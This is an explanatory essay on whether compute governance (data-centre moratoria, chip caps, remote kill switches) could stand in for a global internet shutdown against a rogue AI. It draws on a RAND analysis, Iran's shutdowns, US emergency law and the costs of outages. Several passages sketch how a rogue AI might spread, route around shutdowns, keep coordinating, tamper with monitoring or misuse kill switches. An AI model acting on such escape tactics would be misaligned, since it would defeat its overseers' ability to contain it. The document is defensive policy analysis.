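# Limiting AI by restricting data centres, and whether that can replace shutting down the internet

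## What is being proposed, and what it is meant to stop

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute, the computing power that developers need to build and run AI systems. Most of this power comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and the United States already limits the export of some of those chips. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed going much further by capping the computation used in a single project, banning new data centres, and creating ways to switch off existing ones.

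Many supporters of a construction ban worry about electricity bills and water. Others fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. A system responsible for a loss of control is called a rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics, specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI, and a global shutdown of the internet. All three would do great damage, so a measure that affects only chips looks like an attractive substitute. Whether it could replace them depends on what chips, data centres and networks each do.

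### Chips, data centres and models

An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations of large AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference. Developers use thousands of these chips together in a data centre, an industrial building with the power supply, cooling and internal wiring to make them work as one machine. Training is the computation that produces a model or changes it. The chips run huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and keep adjusting the numbers until the network predicts well. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and they fit in a file. Anyone with the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Running a model is called inference, and it produces every chatbot answer and every step that an AI agent takes on a computer.

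Training a leading AI model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts a leading training run at thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and a single running copy of the resulting model at "perhaps only a few dozen". Running models, known as inference, still uses more computing in total than training does, because so many people use the models at once. But a regulator could easily overlook a single copy, whereas a training run would be hard to miss.

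Three units recur in the proposals. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of a training run. H100-equivalents measure a stock of chips by the number of H100s that would deliver the same computing capacity. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. Megawatts measure the electricity a site draws.

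A worked example, with the figures that Sastry and colleagues use, shows how the units fit together. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A system of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs about 25 megawatts before cooling. Each chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, and if training achieves 30 per cent of that, the cluster performs about 6 × 10¹⁸ a second. At that rate it would take 39 days to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated size of the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4, and a little over six months to reach 10²⁶. A cluster half the size would get there in twice the time. A limit in megawatts therefore restrains how fast a developer can train, while a limit in FLOP restrains how much, and a rule that sets only one of them leaves the other open. (The figures date from early 2024. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the exchange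 rate between megawatts and H100-equivalents keeps moving.)

### Cutting the network and cutting the computing

The internet carries data between machines, but the computing happens inside them, and in a large training run the heaviest traffic passes between chips in the same building. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that inference clusters need constant internet traffic to serve customers, while training clusters typically read data stored on site.

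Cutting a data centre's outside connections would stop customers from using its services and a rogue system inside from reaching other computers, but a training run in the same building could carry on. Cutting the power would stop everything running there, including the training. The internet outside would still work, and any copy of the weights that had already left the building could still be run elsewhere.

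Either cut would also disrupt activities unrelated to AI. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) that data centres support banking, air travel and telehealth. The coalition is an interested party, but its argument would be fair against switching off all data centres. It has much less force against measures confined to AI chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

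### Three aims that the debate runs together

People who call for "shutting down AI" may want to slow its growth, prevent a particular training run, or stop a system that is already running. A measure that works well for one of these aims may do nothing for another.

Slowing the growth of AI compute requires limits on new chips and new data centres. The compute used to train notable AI models has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computation that a dollar buys has doubled only every two years or more. Most of the increase must therefore have come from developers buying more chips, which export controls and construction bans can limit. Sastry and colleagues also describe a more adjustable tool, a compute reserve. A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them at a chosen pace, for instance by filling half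 of each order immediately and the rest six months later. They acknowledge that total compute would still rise and that developers would keep the chips they already had.

To prevent a particular training run, an authority has to learn of it before it starts and have the power to refuse it. Reports from cloud providers could alert the authority, and a legal cap on training could give it that power. Two proposed mechanisms would build the refusal into the hardware. One would use chips that exchange data at full speed only with a limited number of approved partners, so that nobody could assemble them into a large cluster. The other, multiparty control, would let chips begin a large job only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had each signed it cryptographically. Nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle. Sastry and colleagues call this family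 of mechanisms "highly speculative". None of these measures would help with a model that has already been trained.

An internet shutdown serves the remaining aim, which is to stop a system that is running. The nearest equivalent using compute is to have the provider switch off the machines, much as hosting companies take down the servers of illegal drug markets. This works if investigators can trace the system to a provider and the whole system runs on that provider's machines. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies could turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many computers, and "there's no single plug to pull." A regulator might instead disable chips remotely by letting a digital licence stored on them lapse. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or a misaligned AI system could use such a switch to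 attack the computing infrastructure.

Limits on compute might replace an internet shutdown in two ways. They might stop a running rogue system as effectively as a shutdown would, or they might prevent a dangerous system from being built, so that no shutdown is needed. These two possibilities need separate evidence. A ban on new data centres, for example, would not stop a rogue system that was already running. At most, an earlier ban would have left that system fewer chips to move to.

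### Why compute, and what its advocates concede

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but Sastry and colleagues single out computing power because of four properties. It is detectable because an AI supercomputer fills a building the size of several football fields and draws as much power as tens of thousands of households. Only around 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. It is excludable because whoever has a chip can unplug it, and a chip running one person's job is unavailable for another's. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with one company or a handful controlling each of several steps.

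Data and algorithms behave differently. Once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, is the study's example of how such attempts go. Its ratings of each ingredient, and of the model that comes out at the end, are these:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
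|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They favour acting early because the trained model, in the last row, is what might go rogue and scores low on detectability. Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, said in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the study, that governing models once they are in use could prove futile, "like chasing shadows". I see no obvious flaw in this as an argument for controlling training.

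 It also counts against relying on data centres to stop a model that has already escaped.

The study acknowledges both limits and risks. Satellite images can show a building but not what its computers are doing, and an operator might hide a site underground. Closer monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and would create a store of information that spies would want. Authority over compute also gives power over the economy, which large companies could use to their own advantage and an authoritarian government could use against its citizens.

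Heim and colleagues concede that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. They reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so regulators can still control the few leading companies. That reply works if the danger of losing control always lies with the most advanced system. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the compute needed to reach that level will eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

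Some AI work already needs too little computing for data-centre restrictions to catch. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download. Sastry and colleagues nevertheless advise governments to exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, to protect privacy and ordinary business. The gap is therefore partly deliberate, and other policies would have to cover it.

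### From the 2023 appeals to the bills of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, responded in *TIME* magazine that this was far too little. As Data Center Dynamics reported, he wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, the closure of all large clusters of AI chips, and a limit on training compute that governments would lower over the years. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He argued that a first failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone, leaving humanity no chance to learn from it.

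Yudkowsky proposes shutting down large computing clusters before anyone trains an AI that he believes would kill everyone. He would also limit the computing power allowed for training and lower that limit over time, because better algorithms would eventually let developers build such an AI within a fixed limit. The scheme needs every country with large clusters to comply, so he would be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on data centres.

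The United States and the European Union have both set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, but neither banned training runs that exceed them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

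Prohibition returned to Congress in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt construction until Congress passes safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter in support of the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the House version covers any facility above 20 megawatts. The Amazon cluster described above would draw slightly more than that. The bill serves the aim of slower growth, since existing sites could still be used to train and run models.

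A different proposal, Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, followed in September. It would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. It aims to prevent training runs, but it defines the banned systems by ability, which nobody can test before a model exists. A regulator who wanted to intervene before then would probably have to use compute as a proxy. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, covers systems already in operation and would require leading developers to keep the technical means to suspend or shut down their models.

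Of these bills, the moratorium has the most visible support. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, a group of House Democrats called for its passage.

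## How the internet could be shut down, and how far that would go

The internet is a collection of separately run networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's estimate, whose owners have agreed to exchange traffic. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computing researcher at Columbia University, gives this as a reason not to expect an AI to seize all of it: "There is no central switch to flip and no single operating system to compromise." The same design would make it hard for a government to turn the internet off.

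Vermeer asks what the United States could still do if a rogue AI threatened catastrophe and had spread around the world, or was about to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an earlier RAND exercise on a similar situation, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer considers only measures that could reach the whole globe and that the United States could take alone and at short notice. A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to more machines and its existing copies from coordinating.

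He deliberately excludes local measures, such as separating one network from the rest or cutting the power to data centres. He also excludes missile strikes on computing sites, because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. The paper therefore does not test compute governance, and a poor result for its three last resorts is not evidence about what limits on chips could do.

### Withdrawing the routes between networks

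Each network holds blocks of numerical addresses. Its routers announce those blocks to neighbouring networks, the neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers everywhere build a map of where to send data. The Border Gateway Protocol sets the rules for these announcements. If an operator withdraws an announcement, routers elsewhere delete the route and data can no longer reach those addresses, although the machines there are still running.

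A global shutdown by this method would start with the backbone companies, known as Tier 1 providers. They own equipment in many countries and carry one another's traffic for free, which gives each of them access to the entire internet. Vermeer expects that if they all withdrew their routes together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Cutting off the remaining addresses would probably require the other networks to withdraw their routes too.

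The US government would need control of almost every backbone company at the same moment. Nobody publishes a list of these companies, though a ranking of networks by number of customers gives a fair idea. Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. If the government compelled only the American ones, it might isolate the United States while the rest of the world stayed connected. Other operators' monitoring systems would also register the mass withdrawal as a fault and probably start to reverse it or filter it out.

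Vermeer finds no reliable shortcut. Providers could prolong the disruption by refusing new routes and ignoring their neighbours' withdrawals of old ones. Something like ignoring withdrawals happened by accident in a major outage in 2020. A newer security scheme checks route announcements against digital certificates, which depend on only five regional registries, so controlling the registries might replace controlling many separate companies. But few networks use the scheme. In a 2022 survey, which Vermeer warns was not representative, only 15 per cent of respondents had reviewed or tested an early version.

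Even if the government gained control of the backbone and the companies could act within hours, the shutdown would fail if the rogue AI could build fast new routes through smaller networks and private links. Vermeer has to assume it could not, but doubts this assumption would hold against a capable system.

### Disabling the root of the domain name system

The domain name system is the directory that translates the names people use, such as those of websites, into the numbers routers use. The 13 root servers at its top direct a query to the right part of the directory. Twelve organisations operate them, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world to share the load. Nine of the operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

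Twelve organisations in friendly countries are much easier to bring together than all the world's backbone companies, and Vermeer suggests this might be the more manageable route. Each operator would have to shut down all its copies, or send them false records, at about the same time as the others.

Shutting down the root servers would take effect slowly, because most queries never reach them. Intermediate servers store recent answers, and many administrators keep their own copy of the root file. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day, and a rogue AI that was already spreading could do a lot in that time.

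Numerical addresses would still work even then. A person who typed the name of a hospital or a bank into a browser would get an error, but a program that had stored the numerical address could connect as before. Vermeer calls the directory "a solution to a human problem" and thinks a capable AI might manage without it. If he is right, the measure would hurt the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself.

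### Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables

Routes and names only direct traffic, so an attack on either would leave the physical links in place. Vermeer therefore also considers disconnecting the links. Many networks meet at internet exchange points, buildings where they plug into one another's equipment. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, counts more than 1,500 active exchange points. PeeringDB, a database that network operators use, lists over 1,000 with more than one connected network. Submarine cables reportedly carry over 99 per cent of the traffic between continents, and more than 600 were active or planned in early 2025.

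Traffic is more concentrated than these totals suggest. A few exchanges, in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, handle a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer cites a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through the data centres of a single Virginia county. That estimate is a decade old and no longer reliable, but the point about concentration does not depend on it. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic.

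Disrupting most traffic would still leave many machines in contact. Connections within each country and satellite links would survive. Large content companies have also built private connections to one another, including undersea cables, that bypass the public exchanges. To disconnect everything, thousands of people would have to pull cables at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree. Explosives or power cuts would need fewer people, but Vermeer thinks there are too many exchanges to destroy without international help. He concludes that complete physical disconnection is impossible in any useful time.

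The effect of a partial shutdown would depend on what the AI was using the network for. Suppose, for illustration, that its weights fill one terabyte. A link of 10 gigabits a second could carry them in about 13 minutes, while a surviving link of 10 megabits a second would need more than nine days. But even the slow link could send a one-kilobyte instruction from one copy to another in less than a thousandth of a second. Vermeer expects the loss of fast connections to hinder both the AI's spread and its coordination. On these figures, it would probably mainly slow the spread, and existing copies could go on working together over whatever links were left.

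### Containing a rogue AI without removing it

These methods could at best contain a rogue AI, and Vermeer says explicitly that none would eradicate it. Each copy would keep running on its own machine, with whatever tools and physical equipment it controlled there, until someone found and stopped it. The people searching for the copies would also be without the internet. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that AI agents would have to obtain scarce advanced chips to take over the internet on a large scale. A shutdown could stop them from reaching more chips over the network but would not take away those they already had.

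Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool that might remove a rogue AI. One, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. The other would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunting tool would have an advantage if its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. But it would need to be powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI and still obey people, and Vermeer is unsure that anyone could achieve both. He calls both kinds of tool highly speculative, but rates them as more likely to work than the other options.

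Such tools have to travel over a network to find their targets, so a government that shut the internet down immediately might stop its own tools from reaching them. Vermeer sketches a layered strategy of releasing the tools first and then shutting down the internet to limit any further spread.

Nuclear electromagnetic pulses come last in that strategy. A warhead detonated in space produces a burst of energy that can drive damaging voltages through wires and circuits on the ground. Unlike a shutdown, it might destroy the machines on which the AI runs. Vermeer gives several reasons for thinking it probably not viable:

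- **Damage.** Nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded targets.
- **Number of weapons.** One detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.
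- **Harm to the defenders.** The pulses could wreck the power grid and the communications that people would need to go on fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover first.
- **Retaliation.** To other nuclear powers, the launches would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

Where authorities can identify particular targets, Vermeer thinks they would probably do better with a less destructive option, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region. He mentions this only in passing and does not assess whether it would work.

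His broader conclusion is that governments should prepare before a crisis. The options look so poor partly because he assumes the United States acts alone and without warning. With plans in place, many countries could each act within their own territory, and there is plenty of experience of what one country can do.

### What national shutdowns have achieved

Governments often shut down the internet in their own countries. York (2026) reports in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* that shutdowns in 2025 broke the record set in 2024. The best-known early case is Egypt, where the government ordered internet providers to disconnect during the mass protests of January 2011. The providers withdrew their routes, and most of the country stayed offline for about five days.

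Iran is the latest large case and is better documented. It cut off roughly 90 million people for most of the first five months of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) describes this as one of the longest and strictest national shutdowns. Most of the country's foreign traffic passes through one state-owned company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. A research institute runs a second gateway, mainly for universities.

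In 2019 the company used a method similar to Egypt's, withdrawing so many routes that the share of Iranian address blocks visible abroad fell from 85 per cent to 55 per cent. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compared routing records with scans and test connections, and found that by 2022 the company was leaving the routes in place and having its gateway silently discard the data. Between 80 and 88 per cent of Iran's address blocks stayed in global routing records throughout, so a monitor that used only those records would have shown the country as still online.

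On 8 January 2026, Iran stopped almost all its internet traffic in a little over two hours. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs the events from public measurements and a carrier's data. The withdrawal of routes for IPv6, the newer type of internet address, began at 11:42 UTC. IPv6 accounted for less than 1 per cent of inbound traffic, so the average user probably noticed nothing. The main traffic started to fall at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45. At first the authorities also cut the domestic network and landlines, which they had not done during the previous year's war.

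The following table combines the findings of Aceto and colleagues with those of Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka.

| Shutdown in Iran | Length | Main method | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Withdrawing routes and discarding traffic | Near-total, with differences between providers |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Nightly cuts to mobile networks, about 100 hours in all | Fixed lines stayed on |
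| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | Filtering at the gateway | International traffic fell by about 90% |
| January 2026 | 17 days | Discarding traffic at the gateway | About 3% of test connections still got an answer |
| March to May 2026 | 86 days | Discarding traffic at the gateway | About 1% of the usual machines remained visible |

Iran's June 2025 shutdown comes closest to the purpose Vermeer has in mind, because the government justified it as a defence against Israeli cyberattacks. It reduced traffic sharply, but millions of Iranians kept partial access to the outside world by using tools for evading censorship. A capable AI would presumably look for similar gaps.

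Even the 86-day shutdown was incomplete. (The monitoring group NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours, or about 87 days, according to Dovhaniuk, in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*; the first restrictions seem to have begun a day before the full cut.) A scanning service that normally detected about 935,000 Iranian machines still found between 10,000 and 11,000 at the lowest sustained level. Many of these belonged to the mobile network, hosting companies and the state's own backbone. Others were in Iran only according to location records, and their traffic had never passed through the gateway. One Iranian video company kept five of its 15 address blocks online because they ran through a foreign delivery network, which the gateway could not block without disrupting that network's other customers.

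The government also chose to leave some connections open. The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026) reports that a small number of approved SIM cards could still reach certain websites, and that a privileged service called Internet Pro added some traffic in late April. Activists smuggled in Starlink satellite terminals, though analysts doubted that even a large number could restore service nationally.

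Another exception, more relevant to a rogue AI, is that for most of the shutdown Iranians could use the National Information Network, a state-run domestic system that carries approved sites and services. The state had blocked data at its border but left many machines inside the country able to communicate. The same measure might stop copies of a rogue AI in Iran from contacting copies abroad. It would do little about several copies inside Iran unless the government also shut down the domestic network, as it did briefly in January, and gave up the services that the network exists to protect.

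It would also be hard to tell whether the shutdown was working. In Iran, actual reachability stayed at about 2 per cent during April and May, but the number of machines that appeared in scans rose about sevenfold, as if the country were gradually reconnecting. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to equipment at the gateway, which was generating fake replies for addresses that might have no machine behind them. They treat the 2 per cent figure as a lower bound because their own tests tried only one address in each block and could not always distinguish a blocked machine from a silent one. An authority trying to quarantine a rogue AI would need more exact measurements, and the AI might tamper with them.

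Iran could do all this because the state controls the gateway on which other operators depend. It could therefore cut off networks run by separate companies with a single decision, and reconnect them with another in May. By the next day, NetBlocks put connectivity at 86 per cent of its earlier level, although traffic was only at about 40 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times. The world has no such gateway, and no government has authority over all its operators. A global shutdown would therefore require many national ones, and any country that stayed out could still host the AI and serve as a hub for satellite links. Many countries would also find a national shutdown harder than Iran did, because their networks have more routes abroad.

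### What American law allows

The United States has no state-owned gateway, but its president has broad emergency powers over private networks. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communications" and close any radio station. According to Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, the power over wire communications covers telephone and internet networks, and the power over radio covers broadcasting and mobile networks.

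The president must proclaim a state or threat of war before closing wire facilities, but a proclaimed disaster or "other national emergency" is enough for wireless, as Jessica Rosenworcel of the Federal Communications Commission, the national regulator, explains in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. Neither power requires the president to notify Congress in advance. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency".

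In a rogue AI emergency, a president could probably close mobile networks by calling the situation a disaster. But data centres exchange most of their data by cable, and to close the cables the president would have to claim that a computer program with no country behind it amounted to war or the threat of war. The lack of a definition makes that claim easier to make, and would also leave a court with little guidance if a network operator challenged it.

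Presidents have used these powers over older technologies. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces them to a 1912 radio law and describes their use in the First World War. Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, President Roosevelt issued an order on control of radio stations and priority of communications. The notes to the United States Code's *Title 47* show that the order stayed in force until 1947. Nobody has directly applied section 706 to the internet. A Senate committee said in 2010 that the president could use it to take over wire communications and "shut a network down", but Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* shows that the committee immediately added that something about the power was unclear.

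Section 706 also lets the president give some communications priority over others, a milder power that might be more useful. Matthew Conaty, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, warns in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* that a president could use it to slow particular news sites or make social networks harder to reach. In a partial shutdown, the same power could keep channels open for emergency services and the engineers trying to find the AI.

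The *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a 2020 bill, would have restrained all these powers, but it did not become law. According to a summary from Rep. Eshoo's office, it would have given congressional leaders and part of the minority party a role in extending a shutdown order. The government would have had to compensate providers and customers, and federal auditors would have reported on every use of the powers.

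Having the power to shut down the internet does not mean that anyone plans to use it. In November 2026, after a run of faults at banks, airlines and technology companies, viral posts warned that the United States was about to shut down its internet. IBTimes UK's *15 Days Until America Goes Dark* reports that fact-checkers found no such plan. The date in the posts was a backup date for a test of the national emergency alert system.

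An order under section 706 would also have no force outside the United States. At most it could bind the American backbone companies and the nine American operators of root servers. Its power over the root servers is doubtful, because they answer directory queries and do not carry other people's messages, and no president has tested whether they count as facilities for wire communications. The root server operators in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan would answer to their own governments, as would the foreign backbone companies. Unless those companies also shut down, most of the world's routes would stay open.

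## What a shutdown would cost

Even an incomplete internet shutdown would disconnect services that people use every day. In recent years, technical faults have interrupted many of these services for hours or a day at a time, and analysts have estimated the losses. A deliberate shutdown would be worse than any of these faults, because the rest of the internet still worked during them. Customers could use substitutes, and engineers could make repairs remotely.

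### Why so much stops at once

A card payment requires a message from the shop to the bank and a reply, and if either fails to arrive, the sale cannot go through, however much money the customer has. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that a Google data centre near London lost power on 20 October 2026, and customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. Revolut said its customers' money was safe throughout.

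Transport depends on a similar exchange of messages. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that on 13 November a routine router replacement overloaded a system at the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. This caused the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years.

Hospitals and police can return to older methods more easily, though with delays. During a Microsoft outage, Canadian hospitals lost their email, British police forces could not receive crime reports online, and the National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might be late (Financial Express, *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*, 2026). The police asked people with urgent concerns to phone. A general internet shutdown would make that advice less useful, because phone companies now carry many calls over internet connections.

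Faults spread widely partly because many organisations rent computing from the same few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 62 per cent of the cloud market, according to IBTimes Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025*. A second supplier may not help if it relies on the same infrastructure as the first. Scott Dawson, head of the payments company DECTA UK, asked in ITPro's article how many banks know whether their main and backup suppliers use the same Google infrastructure.

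### Three failures and their estimated losses

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026* reports that it affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals, banks and government offices lost systems. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) explains that the new content needed 21 inputs but the program reading it received only 20, and computers crashed when the program looked for the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many machines by hand over the following days.

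Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss from the CrowdStrike outage to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected policies to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the total. The average airline lost $143 million and the average manufacturer $6 million. Factory machines usually take their instructions from controllers on site, which may explain part of the gap. A factory could probably keep running for a while in an internet shutdown too, until it ran short of parts or orders.

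The Amazon outage of October 2025 began in the domain name system. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two automated programs that were updating the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. One program ran late and replaced a newer set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address.

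Engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted another 12. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its link to many of them. It tried to renew all the links at once, and the attempts timed out before it could finish. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this.

IBTimes Australia reports that the Amazon outage affected more than 1,000 companies, including Slack and Snapchat, and gives early loss estimates of between $38 million and $581 million. The upper figure may also include losses from outages at other providers, because the same article gives $581 million as the combined loss from failures at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare.

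Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* traces it to a gateway, a group of servers through which customers reach their email. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix with a hidden defect on these servers. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from the Teams messaging service moved to the same gateway, when nearly 14 per cent of its servers were already offline. Some servers froze under the extra load. Microsoft's software sent their traffic to the remaining servers, causing more to freeze, and within two hours more than 80 per cent had stopped responding.

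CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that Anderson Economic Group, an advisory firm, estimates this outage affected roughly 420 million people and cost employers and users about $7 billion, or about $17 per person affected. The firm puts direct losses from the 2003 North American blackout at nearly $10.7 billion after inflation, or more than $200 for each of the roughly 50 million people affected. Over a similar length of time, losing the internet would presumably cost more per person than losing email and less than losing electricity.

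Delays in reconnecting could add to the cost. Whenever Microsoft's engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, so they had to restore the service in stages. After a global shutdown, billions of devices would try to reconnect to services that had all just restarted, and operators would have to ration access for some time.

### How researchers estimate the cost

Many government shutdowns happen during unrest, which itself harms the economy. A simple comparison of months with and without shutdowns would therefore count some of the damage from the unrest as a cost of the shutdown. The Internet Society (2025) tries to separate the two effects in NetLoss, its online calculator.

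NetLoss first predicts shutdowns and their length from the kind of conflict in a country, whether it held an election, and whether it had a shutdown in the previous 12 months. It then relates the predicted shutdowns to output, unemployment and foreign investment, while allowing for inflation, education, urbanisation and lasting differences between countries. This method works only if elections and earlier shutdowns have no effect on the economy except through the shutdowns they predict. That is doubtful, since investors may postpone decisions around an election, and last year's shutdown may still be depressing business.

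The second stage produces a coefficient for the effect of one day of shutdown. The calculator then uses this formula:

loss = coefficient × 100 × output per day × number of days × share of shutdowns that are of this type

The Internet Society gives the example of a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021. Using a coefficient of 0.0000085, annual output of $10.2 trillion and a share of 35 per cent, it estimates a loss of about $83 million. At that annual output, India produced about $279 billion in ten days, so the estimated loss is 0.03 per cent of output for the period.

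This is hard to believe, partly because the last term in the formula removes 65 per cent of the cost even when the user already knows that the shutdown is total. Without that term, the loss would still be below 0.1 per cent. The coefficient is also a poor guide to a complete national shutdown because the records behind it include blocks on single services and cuts to single regions.

NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* is simpler. It makes rough estimates from public figures on each country's economy and digital sector, using methods from the Brookings Institution and CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation. A November 2021 update moved it to 2020 data, which is now some years old. Top10VPN, a commercial site about tools for getting round internet blocks, uses it to estimate the cost of government shutdowns in *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. IBTimes Australia gives the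 total for 2025 as $19.7 billion, for more than 120,000 hours of disruption in 28 countries.

NetBlocks (2018) launched the tool, with help from the Internet Society, to "support the adoption of rights-based internet governance". Both organisations therefore have a reason to show that shutdowns are expensive. The very low NetLoss figure for India probably comes from the method, since any bias would have raised it.

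Both tools are based on countries that went offline while foreign banks, suppliers and software companies kept working, which they would not do in a global shutdown. NetLoss also assumes the tenth day costs as much as the first. Businesses can rely on stock, cash and paper records at first, and losses would grow as these ran out. For a short shutdown, the estimates may instead be too high, because people make some of the missed purchases later. Neither tool puts a price on deaths from late treatment or unanswered emergency calls.

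### An illustration for the whole world

The figures below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of economic activity a shutdown would stop. They are based on two assumed shares, 10 and 30 per cent, and on world output of $120 trillion a year (about $329 billion a day), a round number close to recent estimates.

| Length of shutdown | 10% of activity lost | 30% of activity lost |
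|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $33 billion | $99 billion |
| 5 days (Egypt in 2011) | $164 billion | $493 billion |
| 86 days (Iran in 2026) | $2.8 trillion | $8.5 trillion |

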